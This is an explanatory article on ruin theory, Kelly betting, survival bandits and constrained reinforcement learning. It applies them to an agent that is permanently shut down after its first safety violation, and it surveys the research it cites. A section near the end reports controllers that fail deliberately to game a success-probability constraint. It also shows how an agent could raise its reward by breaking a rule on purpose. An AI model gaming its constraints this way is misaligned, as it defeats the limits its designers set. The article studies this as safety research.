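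In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues describe two other ways to train for long-run growth. One adds an estimate of the growth rate, based on the geometric mean of recent results, to the usual objective. The other has the agent face the same choice many times within a training episode, so that it experiences how gains and losses compound. Agents trained either way learned to win the coin game.

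All three approaches have so far been tested only in fairly simple environments. Learning a transformation also requires a recorded run that shows how returns develop, but an agent shut down by its first violation can't record what happens afterward. A geometric mean has the same weakness as the logarithm, since a single zero makes the mean zero.

### Agents that misjudge their edge

The Kelly formula also assumes that the agent knows its chances of winning. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a simulated bankroll and asked them to bet on the 2023–24 season of English football's Premier League. The models received decades of match data and could write their own prediction programs. The reward after each day of matches was the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so the ideal strategy was Kelly's.

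Every model lost money on average over five runs. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, did best, losing 8%. Only three of the 25 runs ended with a profit, and several models lost their whole bankroll in at least one run. Giving one model research papers on sports betting didn't help.

The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made it hard to profit, but the models could have avoided most of their losses. They had to place at least one bet each match day, but it could be as small as a penny. The Kelly stake is zero for a bettor with no advantage over the bookmaker, so a model that correctly estimated its chances and followed Kelly would have placed only penny bets.

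Grady and colleagues explain the losses with a formula for expected growth when the odds are fair. A gambler who stakes in proportion to estimated probabilities makes money only if those estimates are closer to the truth than the probabilities implied by the odds. A model can therefore predict matches fairly well and still go broke. The researchers found that the models allowed too little for errors in their own estimates and adapted poorly as the season went on.

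Football bets differ from safety violations, and newer models may manage a bankroll better. But misjudging a probability is more serious when the stake can't be reduced. A gambler who overestimates the chance of winning by five percentage points can bet half the Kelly amount and recover from the losses. An agent that thinks a method carries a 0.1% risk of a violation when the true figure is 5% may be shut down permanently before it can correct its estimate.

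## What does ruin theory add?

A Kelly gambler chooses how much to stake, whereas ruin theory takes the bets as given and gives the probability that the money ever runs out. Blaise Pascal posed a version of the problem in 1656, and actuaries later built a theory of insolvency on the same idea. The main result of ruin theory is encouraging for an agent with a reserve, but little of it applies when the first violation causes permanent shutdown.

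### How quickly a reserve reduces the risk

Suppose a gambler has B units, bets one unit at a time and wins each bet with probability p. Let x be the probability of ever falling one unit below the starting amount. Losing the first bet does this immediately. After winning it, the gambler would have to fall by one unit twice, which has probability x². Therefore

x = (1 − p) + px²,

which has two solutions, 1 and (1 − p)/p. If p is above one half, the gambler's money tends to grow and may never fall back, so x is the smaller solution, (1 − p)/p. Going broke means falling by one unit B times, so the ruin probability is

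((1 − p)/p)^B.

At p = 0.55, a gambler with 1 unit has an 82% chance of eventually going broke, compared with 13% for a gambler with 10 units and 1.8% for one with 20. Of the gamblers who start with 1 unit and go broke, about three quarters do so within five bets. Those who survive the first five bets usually build up a reserve. Their hazard, the chance of going broke on the next bet, then falls fast enough that its sum over all future bets is finite.

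If the chance p of winning each one-unit bet is one half or less, ruin is certain. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (2026) explains why choosing among several such bets doesn't prevent ruin. Suppose a gambler with n units plays until going broke or reaching some higher amount L. No bet gains money on average, so the gambler's average final amount can't exceed n. With one-unit bets, the chance of reaching L is therefore at most n/L, which shrinks to zero as L grows. If at least one available bet gains money on average, the gambler can make the ruin probability as small as desired by starting with a large enough reserve.

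Insurers face the same problem with losses of varying size. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903, an insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums at a steady rate c. Claims arrive at random times, at an average rate λ, and have an average size m. The insurer has a chance of lasting forever only if c is greater than λm, so that premiums exceed claims on average. Lundberg's bound then says that the ruin probability is at most

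e^(−Ru),

where R is the positive solution of cR = λ(E[e^(RZ)] − 1), and Z is the size of a claim.

The proof resembles the one behind the drawdown limit for Kelly gamblers. With this R, the average of e^(−R × surplus) stays at its starting value, e^(−Ru). Since e^(−R × surplus) is at least 1 when the surplus drops to zero or below, the probability of such a drop is at most e^(−Ru).

*Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives R as (c − λm)/(mc) when claim sizes follow an exponential distribution. If an insurer's premiums exceed its claims by 10% on average and it has no reserve, its ruin probability is 1/1.1, or 91%, by a formula in *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019). With a reserve of 50 times the average claim, the probability is about 1%, and with 100 times, it is about 0.01%. As long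 as income exceeds losses on average, the ruin probability falls exponentially as the reserve grows.

### What happens when no reserve can absorb the loss

The number R exists only if very large claims are rare enough, and a fatal violation is like a claim larger than any reserve. A gambler who starts with 100 units and wins each one-unit, even-money bet with probability 0.55 has about a two-in-a-billion chance of ever going broke. If each bet also carries a 0.1% chance of a violation that ends the game, there is a 63% chance that the game ends within 1,000 bets, and a reserve of a million units would make no difference. For an agent whose first violation is fatal, the only part of ruin theory that still applies is the calculation that compounds the risk of a violation over repeated actions.

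A designer could give the agent a reserve by tolerating some violations. In version B, an agent that uses the new method in all 1,000 episodes has a 63% chance of at least one violation, but only an 8% chance of three or more and a 0.4% chance of five or more. Shutting the agent down only at the third violation would therefore make the same behaviour far less likely to end the run. However, the agent never replenishes this reserve, so it would still use it up if it ran forever. Whether the reserve is acceptable also depends on how much each violation harms others, which the reserve doesn't reduce.

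### Learning which options are safe

Unlike the gambler and the insurer, who know their odds, an agent that explores has to learn them, and each trial may use up part of its reserve. At the 2019 Conference on Learning Theory, Filipo Perotto and three colleagues posed learning under this risk as an open problem. They asked for a precise definition of the problem, a tight bound on the best achievable performance and policies that achieve it.

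In a later experiment, reported in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (2021), Perotto, Vakili and colleagues gave standard algorithms a reserve of 10 units and ten options, whose chances of winning ranged from 45% to 55%. An agent that always chose the best option survived for 5,000 rounds in 86% of runs, close to what the gambler's ruin formula predicts. Every learning algorithm ran out of reserves in most runs. UCB1 survived in only 25%. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of options it has rarely tried, so it spends its early rounds sampling bad ones. The much cruder epsilon-greedy survived in 37%. Perotto and colleagues suggest that simple methods have an advantage here, though Thompson sampling, which is more refined, did about as well, at 36%.

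Riou and colleagues answered the open problem for options with rewards of −1, 0 or 1. In their survival bandit problem, the agent plays for at most T rounds and stops if its reserve runs out. They focus on reserves much smaller than T, because an agent with more than T units could never run out.

Rounds with a reward of 0 don't bring the agent closer to ruin, so an option's ruin probability depends only on the ratio of its losses to its wins. The safest option may therefore not be the most profitable. The table shows the options in Riou and colleagues' main experiment, with labels added.

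| Option | Chance of +1 | Chance of −1 | Average reward | Ruin probability with 9 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 13% |
| Quiet | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Losing | 40% | 60% | −0.20 | 100% |

An agent that knew these figures should start with the quiet option. Building the reserve up to 50 would take about 820 rounds on average, and the agent would earn about 41 units less than with the busy option. It could then switch to the busy option with a ruin probability of about 1 in 70,000. If it used the busy option from the start, it would have a 13% chance of losing almost all of the roughly 2,000 units it could earn in 20,000 rounds.

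### Why every learner has linear regret

In an ordinary bandit problem, a good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee this when it might run out of money.

The proof needs only the first round. The agent has no data yet, so at least one of the K options has a probability of at most 1/K of being picked first. Suppose that option is the best. The agent then probably starts with a worse one, which makes it more likely to lose a unit. Even if it plays perfectly from the second round on, it is less likely to survive, and when it doesn't survive, it forgoes reward proportional to T.

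For example, suppose an agent has three units and two options, which win 60% and 40% of the time. If it always uses the better option, its ruin probability is 29.6%. If it uses the worse option once and then always the better one, this rises to 34.6%. Picking the first option at random therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points to its ruin probability. Because the better option earns an average of 0.2 units per round, this reduces the agent's expected total reward by about 49 units over 10,000 rounds and 490 over 100,000. In an ordinary bandit problem, the same random first choice would reduce expected total reward by 0.2 units, however long the run.

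Since no policy is best in every problem, Riou and colleagues look for a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that any policy that does better than it in one problem must do worse in another. They apply this standard to both the ruin probability and regret.

This is a weak standard for ruin. An agent that always used the first option on its list would meet it, because no other policy is as safe in problems where that option is the safest, yet the agent would be certain to go broke if that option lost on average.

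### The EXPLOIT policies

Riou and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the ruin probability. They divide the reserve into one share per option and calculate each option's ruin probability as if the agent used only that option, with only its share. If a policy's ruin probability is below the product of these probabilities in one problem, it must be above the product in another.

A family of policies called EXPLOIT achieves this product exactly. The agent may use an option only while that option's own share lasts, so it goes broke only if every share runs out. With nine units and the three options in the table, each share is three units, and the ruin probability is

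0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1 = 6.4%.

An agent that knew which option was safest could reduce this to 0.2%, so most of the risk comes from not knowing.

Every policy in the family has the same ruin probability, so the designer can choose the one that earns the most. EXPLOIT-UCB uses the UCB rule to choose among the options with some of their share left, but it can permanently stop using a good option after a few early losses. The busy option has a 51% chance of using up its three units at some point, and the agent may then spend the rest of the run with the quiet one, earning half as much.

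EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE fixes this by starting again whenever the reserve passes a new multiple of nB², where n is a number that the designer chooses. At each restart, the agent divides its larger reserve among all the options, including those it had abandoned. With B = 9 and n = 10, the first restart comes at 810 units, so each option gets a share of 270. The chance that the busy option would use up such a share is negligible. If p is the ruin probability of an EXPLOIT policy, the restarts add at most

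p^(nB) / (1 − p^(nB)).

Even with n = 1, this is about two in a hundred billion for the three options in the table. Riou and colleagues prove that the policy is Pareto-optimal for regret if n is about log T, so the agent has to know T in advance. They conjecture that no policy can achieve this without knowing T.

The guarantee applies to very long runs. With n = 10, an agent earning 0.05 per round would need about 16,000 rounds to reach its first restart. Riou and colleagues suggest that n = 1 is a reasonable choice in practice. The first restart then comes earlier, when the reserve reaches 81.

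### Exploit first, explore later

Ordinary bandit algorithms explore first and then exploit what they have learned. Riou and colleagues instead advise exploiting first, by favouring promising options from the early rounds. Once its reserve has grown enough, the agent can explore to find the option with the highest average reward, which it should then exploit until the end.

The delay matters little in a long run. After about √T rounds (only 1,000 in a run of a million), a reasonable policy that has survived will usually have a reserve of roughly √T, and its remaining risk of ruin is very small. If the reserve exceeds the number of rounds left, ruin is impossible.

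Riou and colleagues tested the policies over 20,000 rounds, with 200 runs for most settings and 500 for the last setting in the table. The table shows how often each algorithm went broke, with n = 10 for EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE. The last column gives the eventual ruin probability of an EXPLOIT policy, calculated from the formula.

| Best average reward | Reserve | UCB | Thompson sampling | EXPLOIT-UCB | EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE | EXPLOIT formula |
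| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 9 | 10% | 30% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.08 | 9 | 15% | 31% | 9% | 8% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 30 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| 0.04 | 9 | 57% | 75% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 30 | 68% | 76% | 50% | 56% | 55% |

Thompson sampling, one of the best methods for ordinary bandits, led to ruin most often. But when the options had high rewards and the reserve was 30 units, ruin almost never happened, and Thompson sampling had the lowest regret. This fits the exponential formula and the finding by Jarne Ornia and colleagues that an agent with a large enough reserve can act as though shutdown were impossible. When the best option yielded only 0.01 per round, a reserve of 30 units was far too small.

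Fewer ruins didn't always mean more reward. In the setting with the three options described above, EXPLOIT-UCB was ruined far less often than Thompson sampling but had similar regret, because it often got stuck on the quiet option. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE had the lowest regret there.

When the best option paid 0.04, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE went broke in 52% of 200 runs, although the proven upper bound on its probability of going broke is just over 40%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the program that Riou and colleagues tested may have differed from the algorithm they describe.

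### Does the advice carry over to permanent shutdown?

The advice to explore later depends on a reserve that grows. If the first violation is fatal, safe episodes don't make a later trial less dangerous, so an agent that maximises expected reward in version A should run a worthwhile trial at once. Waiting makes sense only if it lowers the risk of the trial itself, for example because the agent can safely learn about the danger in the meantime.

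A known safe method is also less useful without a reserve. Riou and colleagues consider an agent with K options, one of which never loses. If the reserve is greater than K − 1, the agent can always pick the option with the highest average so far and never run out. It drops each of the other options once that option's total falls below zero, so it loses at most one unit on each. The agent in the worked case also has a safe method, but it has no reserve to absorb a one-unit loss from trying another.

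*SHPRR* (2026) applies the idea of a renewable reserve to an agent that explores only to gain information. The agent's total shortfall against a known baseline must never exceed a fixed amount, and any result above the baseline gives it more room to explore. The paper also caps the number of trials, since an agent with one good option could otherwise continue indefinitely. Under permanent shutdown, however, no number of good results would undo a violation.

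### Should an agent simply minimise its ruin probability?

If survival were the agent's only goal, it would use the known method for all 1,000 episodes in both versions of the worked case, because that would make its probability of ruin zero. It would never explore anything that carried a risk of ruin, however small the risk or large the gain.

An agent that follows the Kelly criterion also avoids any risk of shutdown if shutdown counts as zero wealth, but it still prefers the more profitable of two safe methods. An agent that only minimises ruin is indifferent between them, so if doing nothing is safe, it has no reason to do anything else. Riou and colleagues run into this problem when they estimate reward from the probability of survival. They have to set aside policies that maximise the chance of survival and then earn as little as possible once they are safe.

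Compared with EXPLOIT-UCB, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE may double the agent's reward for the rest of the run if the agent would otherwise get stuck with the quiet option. A strict minimiser of ruin risk would reject that gain if the restarts added even one in a hundred billion to its risk.

Minimising the chance of ruin can also give no guidance. If every bet loses on average, a gambler who plays forever is certain to go broke, so all strategies score the same. Likewise, an agent that runs forever is certain to be shut down if every action carries at least some fixed chance of a fatal violation.

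### When the safest plan is a bold one

The objective is more informative if play can end. Schweinsberg (2005), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, reviews a result by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage about a gambler who wants to reach a target sum in an even-money game and has less than a one-half chance of winning each bet. The best strategy, which they called bold play, is to stake everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

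Suppose the gambler has 10 units, needs 20 and wins each bet 45% of the time. Staking all 10 at once succeeds 45% of the time, while betting one unit at a time succeeds only 12% of the time, because it takes more bets and the odds are against the gambler in each one. If the gambler wins each bet 55% of the time, one-unit bets are better, succeeding 88% of the time compared with 55% for a single bet of all 10.

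Bold play works because the player can stop betting on reaching the target. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (2026) covers the case of a player who must place a fixed number of bets in a losing game. In that case, the smallest permitted stake minimises the probability of ruin, because doubling every stake has the same effect as halving the reserve.

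This lesson does apply to an agent whose first violation is fatal. Suppose the agent has to finish one task, after which it faces no further risk. A careful method takes ten steps, each with a 1% chance of a violation, for a total risk of 9.6%. A method that finishes in one step with an 8% risk is safer, even though a per-step limit of 1% would forbid it.

However, bold play is not always the best strategy when stakes are capped. Suppose a gambler with $49 needs $100 and may stake at most $30 at a time, so bold play means staking $30. A loss would leave $19, and three wins in a row would then lead to $38, $68 and $98, just short of the target. Staking $29 first would leave $20 after a loss, and three wins would then reach $100. If wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is better. Schweinsberg proves that when the maximum stake is an irrational fraction of the target, bold play is never the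 best strategy in a losing game. An agent that minimises ruin therefore has to plan for the particular task, and even if it plans perfectly, it does so without considering what the task is worth.

### A limit instead of a goal

Most of these problems disappear if the designer caps the ruin probability and lets the agent maximise expected reward within the cap. The agent can then explore when the gain justifies it, and it has a reason to prefer the better of two safe methods.

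With a 5% cap in version A, the agent would run the trial if p were 5% or less. In version B, it could use the new method in its last 51 episodes, for an expected total of about 1,024, which is 24 more than with the safe method. Without a cap, the gain would be 94 and the chance of shutdown 33%. The cap therefore gives up about three-quarters of the gain to reduce the chance of shutdown to no more than 5%.

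The rewards also affect an agent's behavior less under a cap than under a penalty for violations. If the new method earned 2 instead of 1.5, an agent facing a penalty of 250 would have a 43% chance of shutdown, but an agent with a 5% cap on that chance would still use the method in only 51 episodes.

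## Can constrained reinforcement learning express a limit on the whole lifetime?

A designer who wants to cap the ruin probability and otherwise maximise reward can use a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which can express the cap exactly. In practice, researchers usually apply a CMDP's limit to one episode at a time or give late violations less weight, and either choice can let the ruin probability rise far above the intended limit.

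### What a limit on expected cost allows

In a CMDP, each step produces a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this as one of the most popular ways to state a safety constraint. If each violation has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted, d limits the expected number of violations.

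The expected number of violations is a poor guide to what happens in any single run. An agent that commits 100 violations in one run out of 1,000, and none in the others, averages 0.1 violations per run. So does an agent that commits a single violation in one run out of ten.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an agent that has two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. If expected damage is limited to 5 and the agent must choose with fixed probabilities, it does best by going left with probability 5/6. Its damage then averages 5, but 17% of runs have no damage and 16% have 10 units or more. If the limit had to hold in every run, the agent would do best by going left exactly five times and then right.

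### When expected cost equals ruin probability

These extremes can't occur if the first violation ends the run. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider systems such as a chemical plant that might explode. They think it inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield, especially if it could kill people, so they keep the risk separate from the reward.

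In their model, the agent stops acting when it reaches an error state. Reaching one costs 1, everything else costs nothing, and there is no discounting. The total cost of a run is therefore 1 if the agent ever reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, which gives

E[total cost] = 1 × P(error) + 0 × P(no error) = P(error).

If the error is a violation that triggers permanent shutdown, and the run is the agent's whole lifetime, this is the ruin probability. Setting d = 0.05 limits the agent's lifetime risk of ruin to 5%.

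The usual way to solve a CMDP is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and solve the result as an ordinary MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes λ as the penalty for breaking the constraint. Many algorithms raise λ when the expected cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below.

λ is the same as the penalty C for a violation, except that the designer no longer has to guess its value. For a 5% cap in version B, λ is about 446, or about 946 if the new method earns 2 instead of 1.5.

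Kushwaha and colleagues also note that the best policy may have to choose at random to use up the limit exactly. This hardly matters in version B, where the agent would use the new method in its last 51 episodes and, 27% of the time, in the episode before them.

Random choices matter more in version A. Suppose the trial carries an 8% risk and the cap is 5%. An agent that ran the trial with probability 62.5% would have a ruin probability of exactly 5%, and its expected total reward would rise by about 7. But once the agent had decided to run the trial, its risk would be 8%. The CMDP allows this because it limits only the risk calculated at the start, so a designer who wouldn't accept it has to rule out random choices separately.

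### The errors from resetting and discounting

Wachi and colleagues define their constraints over episodes of a fixed length. Such a limit resets with every episode, so the risk of a violation compounds over the agent's lifetime. Wang and Gros (2022) make the same point about limits on each step of a mission in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*. Treating the agent's 1,000 episodes as one long run with a single limit solves this problem.

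Discounting costs causes a less obvious error, because a violation after k earlier episodes then counts as γ^k instead of 1. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that the discounted risk can never be higher than the true risk. The table shows how much lower it can be in version B.

| When the agent uses the new method | Ruin probability | Discounted risk, γ = 0.99 | Discounted risk, γ = 0.9999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
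| All 1,000 episodes | 63.2% | 9.1% | 60.7% |
| First 405 episodes | 33.3% | 9.0% | 32.7% |
| Last 405 episodes | 33.3% | 0.02% | 30.8% |

The last row is the plan that maximises expected reward, so with γ at 0.99, a 5% cap on discounted risk wouldn't change the agent's behaviour.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation, but that the two limits are not equivalent. Over a lifetime of N episodes, discounting gives every violation a weight of at least γ^(N−1), so a designer can guarantee a true risk of at most 5% by capping the discounted risk at 5% × γ^(N−1). For 1,000 episodes, the cap is about 4.5% if γ is 0.9999, which is reasonable. If γ is 0.99, the cap is about two in a million, which would rule out almost any risk early in the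 agent's life.

Designers have a practical reason to discount costs. Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm may never settle on a policy if it discounts rewards but not risk. They suggest learning with the discounted risk while using the true risk to decide when the agent has reached its limit. On a grid of 36 squares, the algorithm found the same policy either way. Journeys across such a small grid are short, so discounting distorts the risk very little.

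### Joint chance constraints and memory

When violations don't end the run, a designer may still care mainly about whether any occur. A joint chance constraint limits this directly:

P(at least one violation during the period) ≤ δ.

The probability of any violation is never higher than the expected number of violations, so a limit on the expected number is a safe substitute, as Wachi and colleagues explain. But that limit may be much too strict. An agent with 100 violations in one run out of 1,000 and none in the others has an expected 0.1 violations per run, but only a 0.1% chance of any violation.

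A limit on the average over time, by contrast, can be far too loose. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the joint constraint with one on the average probability of being safe at each step, and warns that this is necessary but not sufficient for safety. An agent that is safe in 95% of steps on average could commit five violations in every 100-step run.

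Wang and Gros avoid the term "joint chance constraint" because some researchers use it for several limits at a single step, others for a limit on a whole mission, and others for a limit on the short period over which a controller plans ahead. Only a constraint on the whole mission can serve as a lifetime limit.

Joint chance constraints are hard to solve because the best action can depend on whether a violation has already happened. Dynamic programming, the method of working backwards that gave the best plan for version B, chooses an action from the current state alone. Suppose a robot reaches a point where a short cut crosses a forbidden area. Taking it might turn a safe run into an unsafe one, but if the robot has already entered that area during this run, the short cut adds nothing to the probability of at least one violation. The robot's position is the same in both cases, so a policy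 based only on position has to treat them the same way.

The solution is to add the missing memory to the state. Wang and Gros added a function, which is exact but makes the problem much harder to compute. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) adds only one yes-or-no variable, which starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 when the system leaves the safe set. For any fixed λ, the result is an ordinary decision process that dynamic programming can solve.

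Under permanent shutdown, the agent needs no extra variable to record whether it has committed a violation, because it would no longer be acting if it had. A joint chance constraint over its lifetime is therefore the same as Geibel and Wysotzki's undiscounted limit.

If the rules allow a certain number of violations, the agent has to remember how many it has left. In Castellano and colleagues' example, an agent without a counter can't go left five times and then right. The only fixed rule that never exceeds the limit is to go right immediately. Adding the remaining allowance to the state solves this, and *Saute RL* (2022) does the same to keep costs within a limit in every run.

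Castellano and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest allowance that makes each action safe. The calculation depends only on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. With an allowance of zero, it rules out any action that could cause a violation, however unlikely the violation is.

### Controllers that fail on purpose

A controller can obey a correct limit on the probability of failure and still fail deliberately. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that minimise average cost while keeping the probability of success above a required level. If failed runs have a low cost, such a controller can reduce its average cost by failing deliberately as often as the limit allows. Earlier papers also reported this behaviour.

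The simplest example is a single choice between an option with zero cost that always fails and an option with a cost of 1 that succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the standard controller picks each option half the time, although always picking the second would double its success rate.

They then simulated a small vehicle that had to reach a target within 15 steps without entering forbidden areas, using as little speed as possible. Running out of time counted as a failure, and the required success rate was 60%. The standard controller sometimes just stayed near its starting point. When it headed for the target, it took a cautious route that required a lot of speed.

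They correct this by minimising only the cost of successful runs. The table compares average costs over 1,000 simulated runs on each of four maps.

| Map | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, corrected | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, corrected | All runs, standard | All runs, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 | 9.84 | 12.53 |
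| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 | 9.46 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 | 8.47 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 | 5.85 | 5.93 |

When the corrected controller failed, it had been trying to reach the target. Its successful runs had a lower cost than the standard controller's on every map, by 1% on the simplest and 24% on the map with balls. The standard controller had a lower average cost over all runs only because the runs in which it gave up had such a low cost.

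The correction also has to ignore some high-cost successful runs. Otherwise, the controller could improve its score by turning a high-cost success into a failure. Schmid and colleagues show that the corrected problem becomes a CMDP if the state includes whether the run is still safe and its accumulated cost. They solved it with dynamic programming and with reinforcement learning, which took longer and found worse routes on three of the four maps.

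A cap on the ruin probability also doesn't stop negative rewards from giving an agent a reason to break the rule. If each of 1,000 episodes gives a reward of −1 and shutdown gives 0, an agent with a 5% cap can raise its expected total reward from −1,000 to −950 by deliberately breaking the rule in the first episode in 5% of runs.

Ignoring failed runs makes sense for Schmid and colleagues' example of a crashed quadcopter, whose battery use no longer matters. It suits version B less well, because the agent keeps what it earned before shutdown. If the agent uses the new method in 51 episodes and survives, it finishes with 1,025.5, whether those episodes come first or last. Its average over all runs, however, is about 1,024 if they come last and 976 if they come first.

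### What a learned policy's certificate covers

Dynamic programming requires knowing the probabilities of each action's outcomes. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) shows how to learn a policy that meets a chance constraint when those probabilities are unknown. The constraint limits the probability that a run's discounted total cost exceeds a threshold.

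The method samples outcomes of every action in every state and uses them to work out a range of plausible probabilities. It then works backwards in time, filling in a table with the highest plausible chance of exceeding the threshold for each state, time and remaining cost allowance. It rounds costs up and allowances down so that rounding errors overstate the risk. It picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass, or reports "unresolved" if none does.

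The certificate guarantees, with high probability over the samples, that the chosen policy will satisfy the constraint when the agent follows it. The same samples cover every candidate policy, so comparing many candidates doesn't weaken the guarantee. But the certificate doesn't cover the sampling itself, which requires trying the dangerous actions repeatedly. The theorem also assumes that each action has a limited number of possible outcomes and that a planner can solve the final optimisation problem.

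Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power network, where a battery helps prevent line overloads. The policy was allowed at most a 15% probability of exceeding the overload threshold. With 1,500 samples for each pair of state and action, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy every time. A method that instead kept expected cost low enough to guarantee the same limit returned no policy with 10,000 samples. Even when it was given the true probabilities, its best policy earned about 0.2% less reward than the first method's best policy.

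Discounting is also a problem here. With γ at 0.99 and a threshold of 0.3, a single violation with a cost of 1 would not exceed the threshold if it happened after the first 120 steps. A designer who wants to limit fatal violations over a long life would need a much lower threshold or a γ much closer to 1.

Lu and Yi's second algorithm trains a policy by trial and error, without estimating the outcome probabilities, and then tests it on new runs. For one constraint, with a safety margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 74,000 test runs. An agent that shuts down permanently after its first violation can't test itself this way.

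Mestres and colleagues go further and bound the risk of each policy that the agent tries during training, with high probability and up to an error term. This is still a limit per run. With a 1% limit, an estimation error of one percentage point and 99.9% confidence, their formula requires more than 160,000 practice runs before each update. At a 1% risk per run, about 1,600 of those runs would include a violation.

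### Stopping the run at the first violation

Some training methods stop the agent when it breaks a rule. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses this to turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. When the total cost in an episode exceeds the allowance, the agent enters an absorbing state and receives a final reward that the designer sets. If this reward is low enough, the best policy is the same as in the original problem.

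The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, so that a policy either breaks the limit or doesn't. When violations happen by chance, a very low final reward makes the agent avoid all risk. A designer willing to accept a 5% chance of shutdown in version B would get an agent that never used the new method. In the experiments, which used final rewards of −10 and −1, lower values made agents more conservative.

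Stopping early saves the agent from spending time learning how to behave in states it should never enter. If 90 out of 100 states are forbidden, then under Sun and colleagues' theory, an algorithm for the original constrained problem has at least nine times as much regret in the worst case as one for the version that stops early.

The drawback is that the agent sees little beyond its starting point, because its early episodes end so quickly. Sun and colleagues therefore added a neural network that summarises the agent's last few steps and helps it apply what it has learned to unfamiliar places. In a maze with lava, the combined method succeeded 10 times out of 10 on an easy level and 8 out of 10 on a hard one. A standard method that adjusts λ succeeded 3 times on the easy level and once on the hard one. In simulated walking tasks, neither algorithm they tested learned to walk unless a fall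 ended the episode.

They also tried early termination on tasks that allow some violations, such as up to 50 in a car-driving task. Ending the episode at the first violation gave higher reward and fewer violations there than keeping track of the allowance. Early termination can fail if the agent has to use part of its allowance. For example, an agent that starts inside a ring of forbidden ground, and may cross it once, would never learn what to do on the other side.

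In all these experiments, a new episode follows each termination. The maze agents trained for about 100,000 steps, in episodes of at most 32, so they started over more than 3,000 times. An agent could step into the lava in one episode and use what it had learned in the next. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent also restarts after reaching an error state. An agent terminated early loses the reward from the rest of that episode, whereas an agent shut down permanently loses every later episode and the chance to use what it learned.

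Most of these formulations limit the risk of a finished policy but don't address the risk while the agent is learning it. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) states that its algorithm, which also adjusts λ, ensures safety only once it has converged. An agent with one life can be shut down while it is still learning, so a lifetime limit has to cover learning too. The table compares the formulations on this point.

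| Formulation | Quantity limited | Period covered | Does the limit hold during learning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CMDP | Expected total cost | Usually one episode | No, standard methods meet it only on convergence |
| Undiscounted CMDP in which the first violation ends the run (Geibel and Wysotzki) | Probability of any violation | One run, which can be a lifetime | No, the agent restarts after each violation |
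| Joint chance constraint | Probability of any violation | A stated period, such as a mission | No, the usual solution assumes known probabilities |
| Corrected joint chance constraint (Schmid and colleagues) | Probability of failure, with costs counted only for successful runs | One run | No, it applies to the finished policy |
| Certified chance constraint (Lu and Yi) | Probability that discounted cost exceeds a threshold | An endless run, with late costs discounted | No, the certificate covers only the returned policy |
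| Per-policy limit during training (Mestres and colleagues) | Expected cost or probability of a violation | One episode | Approximately and with high probability, for each policy tried |
| Limit on total cost in every run (Castellano and colleagues, *Saute RL*) | Total cost, with certainty | One run | No, it applies to the finished policy |
| Limit on cost at every step (Wachi and colleagues) | Cost at each step, with certainty | Every step | Some methods aim for this |
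| Early termination (Sun and colleagues) | Total cost before the episode stops | One episode | No, a violation ends the episode and another begins |

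## Which methods keep to the limit while the agent is still learning?

An agent can break a limit many times while learning a policy that keeps to it. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, trained a simulated train to reach a station quickly without overshooting it. With an ordinary learning algorithm, the train overshot an average of about 103 times during training across three runs, and never in the tests that followed. If the first overshoot had shut it down permanently, it would not have learned the safe policy.

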